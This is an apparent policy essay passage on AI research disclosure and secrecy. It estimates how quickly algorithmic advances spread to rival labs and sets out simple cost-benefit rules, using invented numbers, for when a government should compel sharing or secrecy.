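An official could apply a technique to a model and measure how much the model's capability and misbehaviour change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But an official who looked only at loss would have missed the advances across three successive Claude Sonnet models, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability because later training had improved them.

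The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted could measure a technique's effect on capabilities by comparing finished models with and without it. This would catch immediate gains, but evaluators in 2017 could not have predicted how human feedback would later improve chatbots.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by a former OpenAI researcher, advocates a temporary pause in frontier research by the United States and China, Semafor reports. Under its plan, each side would let the other see all its AI research, so neither would have to separate safety methods from capability advances. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the appeal of sharing everything. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describes having to justify in advance why each piece of information was relevant to safety, which left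 no room to discover unforeseen risks.

Sharing everything would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead, as the post acknowledges. It also relies on governments to monitor every computing centre that could use the shared methods dangerously. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Kaplan's figures undermine this monitoring, because smaller, hidden centres may be enough. A commenter replied that the most capable Claude models may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, every algorithmic improvement makes the monitoring harder.

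### How fast advances reach rivals

Companies have given many of their advances away in papers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured what a developer could have gained from published work alone. They trained small models on public recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to

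12 × 3.7 ≈ 44

or about 1.9 times a year. That is much less than the sixfold saving that Ho and colleagues estimate. Part of the difference may come from methods that companies kept to themselves, but part surely comes from the small scale of the experiments, where some improvements do not show.

Advances also spread when staff change employers. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and several started AI companies. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade secret law still binds former employees, but it is hard to prove that someone used a remembered idea.

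Products are a third source of information for rivals. From a new model, rivals learn that something is possible, and they can study its answers or train on them. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", even when a company wants to set a good example.

Three cases suggest how long an undisclosed advance lasts:

- In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without revealing its size, data or training method. Ho and colleagues score it at 1.60. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 1.40 that July, and Claude 3 Opus reached 1.67 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4.
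- In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with similar results and a published method, about four months later.
- In August 2026 an internal Anthropic model scored 175.8 on the company's index. OpenAI's public GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, three months later, though Anthropic tested the two models under different conditions.

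These cases show when a rival reached the same ability, which it may have done with a different technique. They also cannot separate leaks from independent discovery. Still, they agree fairly well with a calculation from Ho and colleagues' results. Their ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so the gap was

0.2 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.36 years

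or a little over four months. A narrow discovery could stay secret longer than a general advance, but two companies found weaknesses in encryption separately within months of each other.

### When to require sharing

A simple rule can bring these considerations together. A government should make a developer share a method if

n × r > m + d

where n is the number of other developers who would adopt the method and would otherwise lack it, r is the harm that each would avoid, m is the harm from any capability passed on with it, and d is the loss from weaker incentives to invent. All the harms and losses must be in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. The numbers below are invented.

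Suppose four developers would adopt the method and each would avoid 3 units of harm. If the capability passed on does 5 units of harm and weaker incentives cost 2, sharing wins:

4 × 3 = 12 > 5 + 2 = 7

If the method also makes rivals' models much more capable, so that m is 11, sharing is the worse choice, because 12 is less than 13. In this example, the official's decision depends on whether m is above or below 10.

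The number of developers who would benefit matters just as much. If two of the four already had the method, or it failed on their models, the benefit in the first case would drop to 6 and sharing would no longer be worthwhile. For a method that its inventor has published in full, n may be close to zero, and an order would achieve something only if rivals still lacked the know-how. A well-designed fee lowers d. The harm m should include only what happens because rivals get the capability earlier than they otherwise would, as Christiano argued about human feedback.

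Officials will often be unsure about m. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 21. The average is 11, so under the rule the government should not share. But if officials could learn the true value from a trial first, the government could share if m is 1, for a gain of 12 − 3 = 9, and refuse if m is 21. The trial is therefore worth 4.5 on average, minus its cost and any harm done in the meantime because the safeguard is missing. It is worth running before the method is shared because nobody can take a shared method back.

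### When to require secrecy

For a capability advance, the government should require secrecy if

T × (h − f) > k

where T is the number of years until someone else discovers the advance independently, h is the harm that secrecy avoids each year, f is the yearly loss of follow-on invention and defensive work, and k is the cost of running the regime. If the advance is likely to leak sooner, T should be the time until the leak. With invented values of 10 for h, 4 for f and 12 for k, secrecy pays if independent discovery is three years away:

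3 × (10 − 4) = 18 > 12

If it is six months away, secrecy gains only 3, less than the 12 needed to break even. Secrecy breaks even at 12 ÷ 6 = 2 years, which is longer than rivals took in any of the three cases above. At six months, h would have to exceed 28 for secrecy to be worthwhile.

That makes compulsory secrecy a poor choice for most algorithmic improvements, though it may suit an unusually dangerous one. A milder measure can be worthwhile when a full regime is not. If a simple request for silence has a burden of 2 and the developer complies, even six months of secrecy are enough, because their benefit is 3.

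The loss f is hard to estimate in advance. The wartime secrecy orders reduced later work on some inventors' patents but had no detectable effect on later work on government contractors' patents. If f is greater than h, secrecy does harm for as long as it lasts. This might happen with a flaw that many defenders could repair if they knew about it.

### What the rules leave out

Both rules compare sharing with everyone to sharing with no one. Sharing with a few vetted recipients is often better than either. For example, the method that failed the first rule had m at 11. If the government shares it only with the two developers that have the best security, the benefit falls to 6, but m might fall to 3. With d still at 2, m and d would total 5, which is less than the benefit, so sharing would be better than secrecy. A secret capability advance can likewise be shared with people who defend against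 it. If that cuts f from 4 to 1 and changes nothing else, the break-even time drops from 2 years to 12 ÷ 9 years, or 16 months.

Vetting has drawbacks that these numbers don't include. Every recipient could leak the method, and the largest companies will usually find it easiest to qualify, so the scheme could protect their lead. The developers with the weakest safeguards need the method most, but they may be the ones that fail the security check.

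The rules also assume that whoever supplies the numbers is honest and disinterested. A developer that wants to keep a method will exaggerate m, and one that wants to publish an advance will understate h. Officials may get the blame if a published technique helps an attacker, but nobody notices the research that an unnecessary order prevented, so they are likely to overestimate h and underestimate f. An intelligence agency may also want to use a weakness itself, as critics of the NSA fear. The government could reduce this bias by assigning a separate body with no use for the technique to estimate f and set the date when secrecy ends.
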